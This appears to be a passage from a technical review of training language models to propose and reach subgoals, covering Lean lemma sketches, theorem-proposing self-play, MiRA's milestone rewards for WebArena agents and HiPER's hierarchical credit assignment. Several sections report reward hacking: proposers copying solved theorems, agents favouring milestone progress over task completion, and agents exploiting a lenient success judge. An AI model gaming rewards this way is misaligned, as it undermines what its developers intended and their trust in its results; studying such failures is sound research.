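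Qin, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO and sampled 64 solutions to each MATH-500 problem. GPT-4.1-mini first listed the essential steps in the reference solution, and a generated solution counted as having a correct plan if it included all of them. For solutions with a correct plan, GPT-4.1-mini then checked whether the model had carried out the steps without error.

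Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems. Larger models were somewhat better at planning but far better at execution. Reinforcement learning also improved execution at every size and had a smaller effect on planning. For school mathematics, then, both scale and reinforcement learning seem to have helped mainly by reducing mistakes in carrying out plans that the models could already produce.

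This grading measures the quality of subgoals better than any count of phrases, because it depends on what the steps are. But a good plan fails if it differs from the reference solution. Qin and colleagues think this rarely matters on MATH-500, where most problems have one natural approach and need three or four steps. They also expect planning to be much harder in advanced competitions. This difference in difficulty could explain why their result differs from that of Wang and colleagues, whose training and tests included harder problems, but neither study graded the same models on both easy and hard problems.

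Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets models solve new problems. Qin and colleagues found that it produced no solutions to test problems that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts, which they attribute to insufficient planning skill. But Zeng and colleagues found that a trained Mistral model with 24 billion parameters stayed at least 13 points ahead of its base model even when both had up to 128 attempts at each problem. Qin and colleagues also overcame the limit in an artificial task, where the model found new solution paths through reinforcement learning when it could try new actions and apply them to problems with a similar structure.

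## Formal proofs: training a model to propose lemmas

Qin and colleagues had to use one language model to grade another's plan. With formal proofs, a computer can do much of the grading by checking the proof. Lean is a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, and its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A lemma is a statement proved to help prove a larger theorem, so it is a subgoal written out in full.

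### A theorem in two lemmas

This Lean theorem says that a natural number times the next one is always even:

```lean
theorem even_product (n : ℕ) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  have h1 : n % 2 = 0 → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  have h2 : n % 2 = 1 → 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by sorry
  rcases Nat.mod_two_eq_zero_or_one n with h | h
  · exact h1 h
  · exact h2 h
```

Each `have` line states a lemma, the first for even n and the second for odd n. The word `sorry` is a placeholder that makes Lean treat the lemma as proved for now. The last three lines derive the theorem from the lemmas. Researchers call a proof with gaps like these a sketch. If Lean accepts the sketch, the theorem follows from the lemmas, and the remaining work is to replace each `sorry` with a proof.

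This simplifies the definition of usefulness. Once Lean has accepted a sketch, the probability of success given that the prover reaches the subgoals is 1. If the prover has no other way to finish, the sketch is useful when the prover is more likely to prove all the lemmas than to prove the theorem directly with the same effort.

Splitting a theorem can help even when the lemmas are no easier in total. Suppose a prover finds a direct proof in 1% of its attempts and proves each of two lemmas in 10%. Its chance of proving both lemmas on the first try is also 1%. But it can keep a proved lemma and retry only the other. With 32 attempts at the whole theorem, it succeeds 28% of the time. With 16 attempts at each lemma, it succeeds 66% of the time. A system that uses lemmas can therefore beat one that doesn't, even if it was never trained to choose them.

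### DeepSeek-Prover-V2: learning from completed sketches

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) used sketches to make training examples. DeepSeek-V3, a general model with 671 billion parameters, reasoned about a theorem in ordinary language and then wrote a Lean sketch. A prover with 7 billion parameters tried to fill each gap, and could use earlier lemmas when proving later ones. If it filled every gap, Ren and colleagues combined the pieces into a complete proof and attached it to DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, which explained the choice of lemmas.

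They kept a theorem only if the small prover had failed to prove it directly but had proved all the lemmas in its sketch. This comes close to selecting sketches for usefulness, because the same prover failed without the sketch and succeeded with it. Only hundreds of examples met this criterion.

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of DeepSeek-V3 on these examples, along with a larger set of proofs without written reasoning. They then applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepts and 0 otherwise. The model's proofs often departed from the lemmas it had just proposed, so early in training a second reward penalised proofs that left any of them out. Ren and colleagues report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many steps. The second reward trains the model to follow its plan, whether or not the plan is good.

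The table shows results for the final model and for a 7-billion-parameter version trained partly on its outputs. MiniF2F consists mostly of school competition problems, and PutnamBench uses problems from a much harder competition for university students.

| Test | Attempts per problem | 7 billion parameters | 671 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 32 | 75.6% | 82.4% |
| MiniF2F | 8,192 | 82.0% | 88.9% |
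| PutnamBench (658 problems) | 32 | 9 solved | 22 solved |
| PutnamBench (658 problems) | 1,024 | 11 solved | 49 solved |

The larger model did better, but these figures don't separate the quality of its lemmas from its skill at proving them. Ren and colleagues also don't compare the model with one trained without the sketches. They do test a mode that skips the written reasoning, in which the large model solved 16 PutnamBench problems instead of 49. But the reasoning contains much besides lemmas, and on MiniF2F it made the outputs about nine times as long.

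One result suggests that DeepSeek-V3 could choose good lemmas without special training. DeepSeek-V3's sketches, combined with the small prover, solved 220 of the 244 MiniF2F problems set aside for training. The final large model then had up to 8,192 attempts at each of the other 24 and solved two. Those 24 were presumably the hardest, so the model may still have improved, but the result is no evidence that training gave it better lemmas.

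### Rewarding lemmas when the theorem fails

A model that proves only two of three necessary lemmas gets no outcome reward. Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024), in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, had already tried to fix this in Isabelle, another proof language. Their 7-billion-parameter model could propose lemmas mid-proof and prove them separately, sometimes with further lemmas. Any lemma with a complete proof earned a reward of 1, even if the original theorem remained unproved.

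The model also had to learn which lemmas to propose. If a proof of length h uses lemmas l₁ to l_k and the theorem follows from them, its weight in training is

w = γ^h · V(l₁) · V(l₂) · … · V(l_k)

where V is a critic's estimate of the chance that the current model can prove a lemma, and γ is a number below 1 that favours short proofs. A proof that relies on lemmas with estimated chances of 0.8 and 0.5 has a weight of 0.4 before the length penalty, while a direct proof has a weight of 1. If the theorem doesn't follow from the lemmas, the weight is zero. The product estimates whether this particular executor can reach all the subgoals, assuming that success at one lemma is independent of success at another.

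The table gives the percentage of theorems that each model proved at least once in 16 attempts. The newer theorems appeared after the model's pretraining data.

| Training | Main test | Newer theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no lemma proposals | 43.4 | 39.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no lemma proposals | 42.4 | 37.7 |
| Supervised, with lemma proposals | 40.8 | 36.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, with lemma proposals | 45.5 | 39.5 |

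The model did worse when trained to imitate human-written lemmas than when it proposed no lemmas. Reinforcement learning more than made up for this loss on the main test, and it helped only when the model could propose lemmas. On the newer theorems, however, the final model scored only 0.1 points higher than the simplest baseline. Most of the gain came from theorems whose human proofs needed few levels of lemmas.

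Better choice of lemmas is one possible explanation. Another is that the model got extra practice at proving, since 37.7% of the lemmas it proved during training were not in its dataset. Some of these only reworded lemmas from the dataset, which Dong and colleagues compare to data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training examples.

The 2025 paper *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4* tested a similar idea during reinforcement learning. Training on lemma-based proofs continued to improve the model after ordinary reinforcement learning had plateaued. The paper gives two reasons: lemmas lead the model to try more varied proofs, and they provide new training problems. This is evidence that decomposition helps a prover learn, but the new training problems would help even if the model never got better at choosing lemmas.

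### Swapping the model that proposes the lemmas

In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) came much closer to isolating that choice. Their system proves that computer programs meet their specifications. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples generated by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, including 281,000 of splitting a goal into lemmas and 151,000 of proving lemmas. They then used GRPO to improve the splitting, while still training the model to imitate successful proofs.

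The reward for a set of lemmas doesn't depend on whether anyone later proves them. It is zero unless Lean confirms that the goal follows from the lemmas and a program finds no counterexample to any of them. For sets that pass, the reward depends on how much simpler the lemmas are:

r = max(1 − d̄/d(G), 0)

Here d(G) is the number of operators in the goal G, such as "and", "for all" or a function on lists. The term d̄ is a smooth version of the largest operator count among the lemmas:

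d̄ = T · ln(Σ exp(d(lᵢ)/T))

where the sum runs over all the lemmas lᵢ and T sets the amount of smoothing. In one of the paper's examples, the goal has 18 operators and its two lemmas have 7 and 8. With T = 1, d̄ is 8.3 and the reward is 0.54. A copy of the goal would earn nothing.

Li and colleagues then swapped the models that proposed and proved the lemmas. The table shows the percentage of 189 verification problems that each pair solved.

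| Lemmas from | Proofs from | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No lemmas | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4 |
| Trained model | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Trained model | 59.2 |
| Trained model | Trained model | 68.8 |

With Gemini 3 Flash as the executor, the trained model's lemmas led to about seven more solved problems than GPT-5.2 Pro's. The gain was largest, about 18 problems, when the trained model was the executor, as one would expect if it had learned to propose lemmas that suit its own proving. Training can evidently produce a small planner whose lemmas are more useful than a leading commercial model's, at least in this narrow field.

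The swap doesn't compare the planner with its own earlier versions, but Li and colleagues did compare the whole system before and after reinforcement learning. Success rose from 26.9% to 29.1% with one run per problem and from 66.1% to 68.8% with 32 runs. They trained the system only once, so the gain could be partly chance. Supervised fine-tuning and the search procedure account for most of the performance. The same search procedure raised GPT-OSS-120B, which had no special training for the task, from 20.1% to 44.9%.

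*ProofCompass* (2025) gives a more direct example of why a planner should suit its executor. A small prover needed an average of 17.25 attempts when a general language model wrote its lemmas, and 12 when the lemmas came from the prover's own failed attempts. The general model's lemmas were often correct, but they could be written in a form the prover didn't normally use, such as "x belongs to this set of values". The averages cover only four runs.

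Results from other recent systems show large gains from using lemmas but provide less evidence about how training affects the lemmas. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) is a 560-billion-parameter model from Meituan, trained both to write sketches and to complete them. With a nominal limit of 32 attempts, it solved 10.4% of PutnamBench when it wrote whole proofs with feedback from Lean and 28.9% when it wrote a sketch first. The same trained model produced both results, so the difference measures the value of its sketches, not the effect of training on them.

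ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) solved 580 of 660 PutnamBench problems. It has a separate sketch model, trained with reinforcement learning, that turns proofs in ordinary language into Lean sketches. If the prover can't prove a lemma, the system splits that lemma into smaller ones. The prover alone solved 359 problems, but the full system also had a third model to write the ordinary-language proofs and used much more computation.

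### Lemmas that don't help

When Lean accepts a sketch, it has checked only that the theorem follows from the lemmas. The theorem about n(n + 1) would also follow from each of these bad choices of lemmas.

| Problem | Example | Typical safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The lemma is false | "n is even" | Look for a counterexample |
| The lemma is as hard as the theorem | "n(n + 1) is even" | Require the lemmas to be simpler |
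| The lemma is true but irrelevant | "n + 0 = n", next to a full proof | Remove lemmas that the proof doesn't need |

False lemmas are common. Li and colleagues' system tests each lemma on random inputs, and it found at least one false lemma in 32% to 46% of runs, depending on the benchmark. Random testing takes little compute but can miss rare counterexamples. *Seed-Prover 1.5* has a language model try to prove or refute each lemma in ordinary language, and rejects the sketch if any lemma is false. The model also has to account for Lean's conventions, such as 1/0 = 0, which can make a familiar mathematical statement false in Lean.

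A lemma that restates the theorem is no easier to prove than the theorem itself. Dong and colleagues discard any proof in which a proposed lemma directly implies the theorem. Li and colleagues' operator count also penalises restatements, but a statement with few operators can be extremely hard to prove. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Even so, the count predicted fairly well which of Li and colleagues' problems their system would solve, with an AUROC of 0.903.

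*Seed-Prover 1.5* uses a language model to judge how much easier the lemmas are. This judgment can reflect mathematical content, but the reward again depends on a model's opinion, as it does with model-written milestones in web tasks. The sketch model gets a reward of +1 if Lean accepts the sketch, the judge's score is at least 0.7 and there are at least three lemmas. Otherwise it gets −1. The two-lemma sketch at the start of this section would therefore get −1, however good its lemmas were.

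On research problems, a lemma can also assume the hard part instead of proving it. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test on theoretical computer science, instructs its planner not to assume a bound "that is itself the hard part", and not to paraphrase the goals it is already working towards. These instructions are in the prompt, so they limit what the planner proposes without training it.

Irrelevant lemmas do the least harm to a proof, but they use up some of the prover's attempts. Dong and colleagues remove a lemma if the proof still works without it. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) found that proofs directly used only a small fraction of the lemmas discovered in advance. Lemmas discovered during a proof attempt were fewer but often immediately useful, perhaps because the planner could base them on where the proof had stalled.

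A reward for proving lemmas can encourage irrelevant ones. *Bourbaki* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2025) guides a search partly by how many intermediate statements Lean has verified, and proving "n + 0 = n" would add to that number. The search still solved 26 PutnamBench problems using two existing 7-billion-parameter models without further training, while one of those models alone solved 10. The number of verified statements can thus be a good guide during a search, but training a model to maximise it would reward trivial statements.

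### Inventing theorems for practice

Some systems train a model to propose theorems for a prover to practise on. Such a theorem need not appear in the final proof, so it is a subgoal of learning instead of a step in a proof. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, gave a proposer theorems that the prover hadn't yet solved and asked it for simpler, related ones. If the prover solves a practice theorem in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

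R = (1 − s) · (relevance and clarity score)

A practice theorem scores zero if the prover never solves it or if it is among the easiest 30% in the batch. A frozen copy of the original model gives the second score. Without that score, the proposer learned to write long, convoluted theorems that were difficult but from which the prover learned little. More than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or".

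With the score, a 7-billion-parameter prover eventually solved more of the 3,323 target theorems than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did in four attempts at each. This comparison greatly favours the small model because it trained on the targets for 200 rounds. The comparison between frozen and trained proposers is more informative. The frozen proposer worked less well because the prover soon had nothing left to learn from its theorems. Training the proposer helped here, provided that the reward measured more than difficulty.

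*CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a proposer for theorems that should change the prover in the right direction. The reward is higher the more closely training on the new theorem would move the prover's parameters in the same direction as training on a theorem it has already solved. The proposer had access to the solved theorem and soon learned to copy it with different names, which produced a very close match. At the peak, 96% of the eligible theorems were near copies.

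Multiplying the reward by (1 − J), where J is the overlap between the words and symbols of the two theorems, suppressed the copying. The corrected method solved as many target theorems as rewarding difficulty alone and used 40% less computing time, although each method was run only once.

### Lemmas on harder problems

The full *Seed-Prover 1.5* system's proportional gain over its prover alone was largest on the hardest problems. Of 100 graduate-level problems, the prover solved 57 and the full system solved 80. Of another 100 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond, the prover solved 10 and the full system solved 33. Splitting a theorem may matter most when direct proofs are rare, but the third model and the extra computation could again explain part of the gain.

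Choosing lemmas for research also takes knowledge that competitions don't test. *Seed-Prover 1.5* points out that competition problems don't require knowledge of particular research papers, while major progress in mathematics typically depends on combining ideas from many papers. A planner for research therefore has to find relevant earlier results as well as propose its own lemmas.

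## Web navigation: rewarding progress through milestones

No program can confirm that reaching a set of subgoals completes a task on a website, as Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its lemmas. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced MiRA (Milestoning your Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Agent), which instead has a strong language model write subgoals, called milestones, and check whether a smaller model reaches them. The smaller model earns an extra reward for progress through the milestones during reinforcement learning. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in November, adds more tests and makes one important correction.

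Both versions use WebArena, a simulated set of websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map. The full benchmark has 812 tasks, but many are faulty. According to *WebATLAS* (2025), people could complete only 78% of the 812. Most of the results are therefore for WebArena-Lite, a checked subset of 165 tasks.

### Agents that get stuck

Wang and colleagues first examined why existing agents fail. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort failed attempts into four categories by fixed rules, and its labels matched human labels in 37 of 40 test cases. The most common failure was "get stuck midway", in which the agent keeps repeating an action or a short sequence of actions. This accounted for 42% to 49% of failures across the Gemini and Gemma models they examined.

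The true share may be higher. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the four failure categories and the success rate add up to about 98%, so the 48% for getting stuck looks like a share of all attempts. Getting stuck would then account for about 64% of its failures.

Wang and colleagues interpret these loops as a planning problem, but we can't tell from the repetition whether the agent had a bad subgoal or couldn't reach a good one. One agent had to find the college where the series *The Chair* was filmed and then locate it on a map. Finding the right Wikipedia page was a sensible first subgoal, but the agent opened the page for a 2007 film with the same title.

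### From milestones to a progress score

Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the task and a screenshot of the starting page, along with a few examples, and writes a fixed number of milestones, usually four. For the task of reporting the total of a particular invoice, it wrote:

1. Navigate to the invoices section.
2. Search for the invoice.
3. Open its details.
4. Identify the total.

As the agent works, Gemini 2.5 Pro also acts as the checker and marks which milestones the agent has reached at each step. These marks become labels between 0 and 1 for training a progress model, which estimates how far along an attempt is. If the agent reaches milestone j at step t_j and the next one at step t_(j+1), the label at a step t between them is

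label = (j + (t − t_j) / (t_(j+1) − t_j)) / K

where K is the number of milestones. The paper's example has three milestones, reached at steps 2, 4 and 6 of a nine-step attempt. We can apply it to cancelling an order, where the agent opens the list of orders, opens the right order and presses the cancel button. It then spends three more steps confirming the cancellation and ending the attempt.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
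|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestones reached | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Progress label | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The label at step 6 is 0.80 rather than 1 because MiRA treats the last milestone as complete only when the attempt ends. Otherwise the agent would earn nothing extra for the confirmation steps it must take to finish the task.

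The extra reward for a step is 0.3 times the rise in estimated progress. If the progress model reproduced these labels exactly, the agent would receive 0.05 for each of the first four steps and 0.02 for each of the last five. These extra rewards would total 0.30, on top of the usual reward of 1 for success.

The labels are crude because a wasted click between two milestones gets as much credit as a necessary one, and an easy milestone counts as much as a hard one. Training on many attempts should average out some of the wasted clicks. Wang and colleagues also used only successful attempts for these labels, and removed attempts with long loops or 15 or more steps from the initial training data.

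### Shaping rewards without changing the goal

Extra rewards can easily teach the wrong behaviour. If an agent earned 0.1 every time it opened the list of orders, it could open and close the list repeatedly and never cancel anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this, called potential-based reward shaping. It gives every state s a score Φ(s), the potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

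r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps into the attempt counts γ^t times its value. In a three-step attempt, the extra rewards therefore add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the intermediate states cancel in an attempt of any length. The potential of a final state must be zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same, but the agent gets feedback sooner. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other extra reward that depends on the move between states can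 change the best policy.

MiRA uses a similar formula, with the progress model P as the potential:

r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)], with α = 0.3

In the March version, Wang and colleagues suggested that this wouldn't bias the agent away from completing the task. In the November version, they state that the guarantee doesn't apply, because the formula leaves out γ and because the critic that estimates the chance of success learns only from final outcomes, without the extra rewards.

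A third departure may matter more in practice. The progress labels end at 1 instead of 0, so the agent keeps the extra reward when the episode ends. An agent that completes nearly every milestone and then fails still keeps almost 0.3. Suppose one route succeeds half the time and ends with an average progress score of 0.9, while a shortcut succeeds 60% of the time but scores only 0.3 because it skips the usual pages. Without discounting, the first route earns 0.5 + 0.27 = 0.77 on average and the shortcut earns 0.6 + 0.09 = 0.69, so training would favour the first route even though it succeeds less often.

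MiRA's progress model also takes past actions into account and changes during training, but these features are less of a problem in theory. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on past states, and *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes an extension to potentials that change over time.

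### Results on WebArena

The agent trains in six rounds. After each round, it gets new practice tasks similar to the ones it failed, mostly from a pool of 1,573 generated tasks that the researchers screened for overlap with the test. The main comparison is with WebRL, an earlier method that also generates practice tasks from failures but rewards only the final outcome. DigiRL is another reinforcement learning method that doesn't use milestones. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed in one attempt.

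| Training | Gemma-3-12B, WebArena-Lite | Gemma-3-12B, full WebArena | Llama-3.1-8B, WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | – | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 30.9 | 18.8 | 20.6 |
| DigiRL | 33.3 | – | 30.3 |
| WebRL | 35.1 | 24.0 | 38.8 |
| MiRA | 43.0 | 30.4 | 41.2 |

Most of the improvement in success rate from 6.4% to 43.0% came from supervised fine-tuning, before MiRA began. The difference between 35.1% and 43.0% is a fairer measure of the milestones' effect, because the two Gemma agents started from the same fine-tuned model, trained for the same six rounds and took the same test. When Wang and colleagues removed only the progress model from MiRA, the success rate levelled off at about 35%, which gives almost the same estimate.

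The gain was about 13 of the 165 tasks. It was largest on the shop's administration pages (from 40.0% to 54.3%) and GitLab, a site for managing software projects (from 43.3% to 56.7%), where tasks tend to follow a fixed procedure. There was no gain on the map site. MiRA was also 7.5 points ahead of the version without milestones when each agent had eight attempts at every task and needed only one success, so the milestones did more than make the agent consistent on tasks it could already solve occasionally.

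The evidence from Llama is weaker. MiRA's lead is 2.4 points, and each score has a standard error of more than one point. The WebRL agent was also a published model that had not been trained for the same number of rounds, and its developers report 42.4% in their own setup.

### Prompting with milestones

Milestones can also help a model that gets no further training. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro keep a checklist of milestones and review it at every step, marking what it had achieved and deciding what to aim for next. Its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, and the share of attempts in which it got stuck fell from 48% to 40%.

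Some of this gain may come from extra reasoning. With the checklist but only 256 tokens of reasoning per step, Gemini completed about 24% of the tasks, barely more than without the checklist. With 8,192 tokens it completed about 32.5%. The paper includes no test of Gemini without the checklist at these token limits, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the milestones.

Checking progress may also matter. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) tested an agent that wrote its full plan in advance. That agent completed 36.3% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 38.4% for the standard agent.

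### What happened when parts were removed

MiRA combines two estimates of how good each action was. One uses the critic to look a single step ahead, and the other adds up the rewards that actually followed. Without the second estimate, the success rate fell to about 25% early in training, because the critic was still unreliable, but recovered to about 37% by the last round. Replacing MiRA's update rule with one based on KL divergence gave a success rate of about 33%.

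The weight of the milestones, α, also matters a great deal. The researchers varied it in a smaller experiment, whose scores aren't comparable with the main result of 43.0%.

| Weight of the progress reward (α) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 30.9 | 31.5 | 36.4 | 28.5 | 25.5 |

At 0.5 and above, the agent did worse than with no milestones. Wang and colleagues think it learned to prioritize progress on the milestones over completing the task, as expected from the theory.

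In the same setting, Wang and colleagues found that the success rate fell from 36.4% to 32.8% when the critic also learned from the extra rewards. It fell from 36.4% to 29.1% without MiRA's filter on old attempts, which keeps only successful ones that the current model finds neither very predictable nor very surprising. The benefit of milestone rewards therefore depends on the rest of the training method.

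### How well milestones predict success

Wang and colleagues measured how well the share of milestones an attempt completed predicted its success, and found an AUROC of 0.84 (0.5 is chance). Of the attempts that completed every milestone, 21% still failed (a precision of 0.79). But 40% of successful attempts were not credited with every milestone (a recall of 0.60), either because they skipped one or because the checker failed to detect its completion.

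These attempts came from a Gemma agent trained with MiRA, so they are a poor independent test of the milestones. MiRA rewards the agent for reaching these milestones, which makes its successful attempts more likely to include them. The researchers also revised the examples in the milestone prompt until the prompt did well on this kind of test, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

The November version compares three agents using the same kind of milestones and the same checker.

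| Agent | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

Gemini had no MiRA training, so the milestones' predictive power doesn't depend on that training. But Gemini also wrote and checked the milestones, and it may tend to take the routes it would write down. A fully independent test would need a strong agent from a different developer.

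Some milestones also just restate the task, like the fourth one in the invoice example, so they predict success without being useful. Comparing the success rates of agents trained with and without milestones therefore gives better evidence than these correlations.

### Completing milestones without finishing the task

Any reward for intermediate steps creates a risk of reward hacking, where an agent earns reward without doing what the designers wanted. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate screens, describes a tradeoff in which more frequent rewards speed up learning but also make reward hacking more likely.

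One of MiRA's milestone lists shows how this could happen. The task is to like all of a user's posts in one forum, and the last two milestones are to like the first post and then "all other visible posts". An agent could satisfy both and still miss posts on a later page.

MiRA has several safeguards. A separate model judges whether the task succeeded, and the critic learns only from that judgment. The progress model learns only from successful attempts, so a milestone is credited as part of a route that worked. The low weight also keeps the total bonus well below the reward for success.

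These safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it. After training, Gemma got stuck less often (about 21%, down from 33% after supervised fine-tuning), but cases where it stopped with a wrong answer or on the wrong page rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues saw the same shift in all the trained agents, so milestones can't be the only cause. They attribute it to the large reward for a successful finish and to a judge that often accepts the right page without checking the answer. An agent could exploit that weakness however much weight the milestones had.

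Another safeguard, which MiRA doesn't use, is to phase out the milestone reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes a method that reduces the extra reward until only the real one is left, which restores the guarantee by the end of training. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) reduce the milestone reward after each pass through the training data. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to operate a simulated Android phone. It completed 32.8% of the tasks before training, 39.7% after training with outcome rewards alone, and 44.0% after training with both outcome and milestone rewards.

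### The trained model did not choose the subgoals

The main limit of MiRA's evidence is that a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the subgoals. Gemma wrote none of them, and its instructions didn't include them. It received the task, its past actions and the current page, and produced one action at a time. Training rewarded it for reaching states that Gemini had described, so the rise from 35.1% to 43.0% is evidence that Gemma became better at reaching subgoals, but not that it became better at proposing them.

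The pattern of completed milestones fits this. Before reinforcement learning, the agent typically spent the whole attempt on the first two milestones. By the sixth round, it moved through all of them in order.

Gemma may also have learned to aim for these states without being told to, as the small networks in the grid-world experiments represented subgoals that nobody had labelled. Wang and colleagues think training built the milestones' order into the model, but they didn't test this by comparing the milestones Gemma writes before and after training.

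Better execution alone can produce gains of this size. *Back to Basics* (2026) used an untrained planner on WebArena-Lite and trained only the executor, which raised the success rate from 30.7% to 36.4%. Adding the untrained planner to a single agent had raised it from 27.1% to 30.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Zheng and colleagues' method takes subgoals from the agent's own successful attempts rather than from a stronger model's idea of how to do the task. A language model extracts these milestones and revises them when the agent finds a better route. This makes it more likely that the agent can reach them, but the agent must first succeed at least once, and it still doesn't propose the milestones itself. *Plan-and-Act* (2025) does train a planner for web tasks, using supervised fine-tuning, but it also fine-tunes the executor, so we can't tell from the full system's success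 which of the two improved.

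## Household and shopping tasks: giving credit to the subgoal itself

MiRA trained an agent to reach milestones that a stronger model had written. If an agent writes its own subgoals, reinforcement learning can also change which ones it chooses, as long as the algorithm can estimate how much each subgoal contributed to the result. *HiPER* (ICML 2026) proposes a way to make this estimate and tests it in two text environments, ALFWorld and WebShop.

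ALFWorld simulates a house. The agent receives a task such as "cool some cup and put it in cabinet", a list of the furniture and, at every turn, a list of permitted actions. *GraphHCA* (2026) counts 3,827 tasks of six types: placing an object, examining one under a lamp, placing one after cleaning, heating or cooling it, and placing two objects. WebShop simulates an online shop with over 1.1 million products and about 12,000 written instructions. One instruction is to find a short-sleeved men's shirt in bright aqua, size x-small, for under $60. The HiPER agent had up to 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, and received a reward for success only at the end.

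### From options to written subgoals

HiPER builds on the options framework, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option is a course of behaviour that lasts several steps, with its own policy for choosing actions and a rule for when it ends. A higher-level policy chooses among options instead of single actions. Later methods learned the options from experience, but researchers still had to fix in advance how many there would be.

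In HiPER, any short text can be an option. At every turn, a single language model writes KEEP or SWITCH, then its current subgoal, then an action. After KEEP it copies the previous subgoal, and after SWITCH it writes a new one. Under the prompt's instructions, a subgoal should take a few actions to reach and must not be a single action or the whole task.

The model both chooses subgoals and carries them out, which complicates learning. Even a sensible subgoal like "find a cup" earns little credit while the model is still bad at finding things.

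### Three decisions, three advantages

Let s_t be the situation at turn t, o_t the subgoal and a_t the action, and let q_t be 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP. The policy gradient is

∇J = E[ Σ_t ( ∇log π(q_t | s_t, o_(t−1)) · A_switch + q_t · ∇log π(o_t | s_t) · A_subgoal + ∇log π(a_t | s_t, o_t) · A_action ) ]

J is the expected reward, and ∇J is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise it fastest. Each ∇log π is the direction that makes one decision more likely, and it is weighted by that decision's advantage. The factor q_t removes the subgoal term when the model only copies its old subgoal.

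To estimate the advantages, HiPER divides an episode into segments, which are stretches of turns with the same subgoal. A critic estimates V(s), the expected reward when the agent is about to write a new subgoal, and V(s, o), the expected reward while it pursues subgoal o. For an action, the basic quantity is the change in the estimate over one turn:

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_(t+1), o) − V(s_t, o)

Here r_t is the reward at that turn and γ is the discount factor. On the last turn of a segment, V(s_(t+1)) takes the place of V(s_(t+1), o). For a subgoal, it is the change over the whole segment, from turn b to the start of the next segment at turn b′:

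δ = (discounted rewards in the segment) + γ^(b′−b) · V(s_b′) − V(s_b)

An action's advantage is the sum of the changes from its own turn to the end of the segment, while a subgoal's runs from its own segment to the end of the episode. In both sums, each successive change is weighted by another factor of λ, which HiPER sets to 0.95, in addition to any discounting.

The advantage of the switching decision is

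A_switch = (q_t − β_t) · (V(s_t) − V(s_t, o_(t−1)))

where β_t is the probability that the model gave to SWITCH. Suppose an agent has just picked up a cup. Its chance of success is 0.6 if it writes a new subgoal and 0.2 if it sticks with "find a cup", and it switches with probability 0.7. SWITCH then has an advantage of 0.3 · 0.4 = +0.12, and KEEP has −0.7 · 0.4 = −0.28.

### Credit in a six-turn episode

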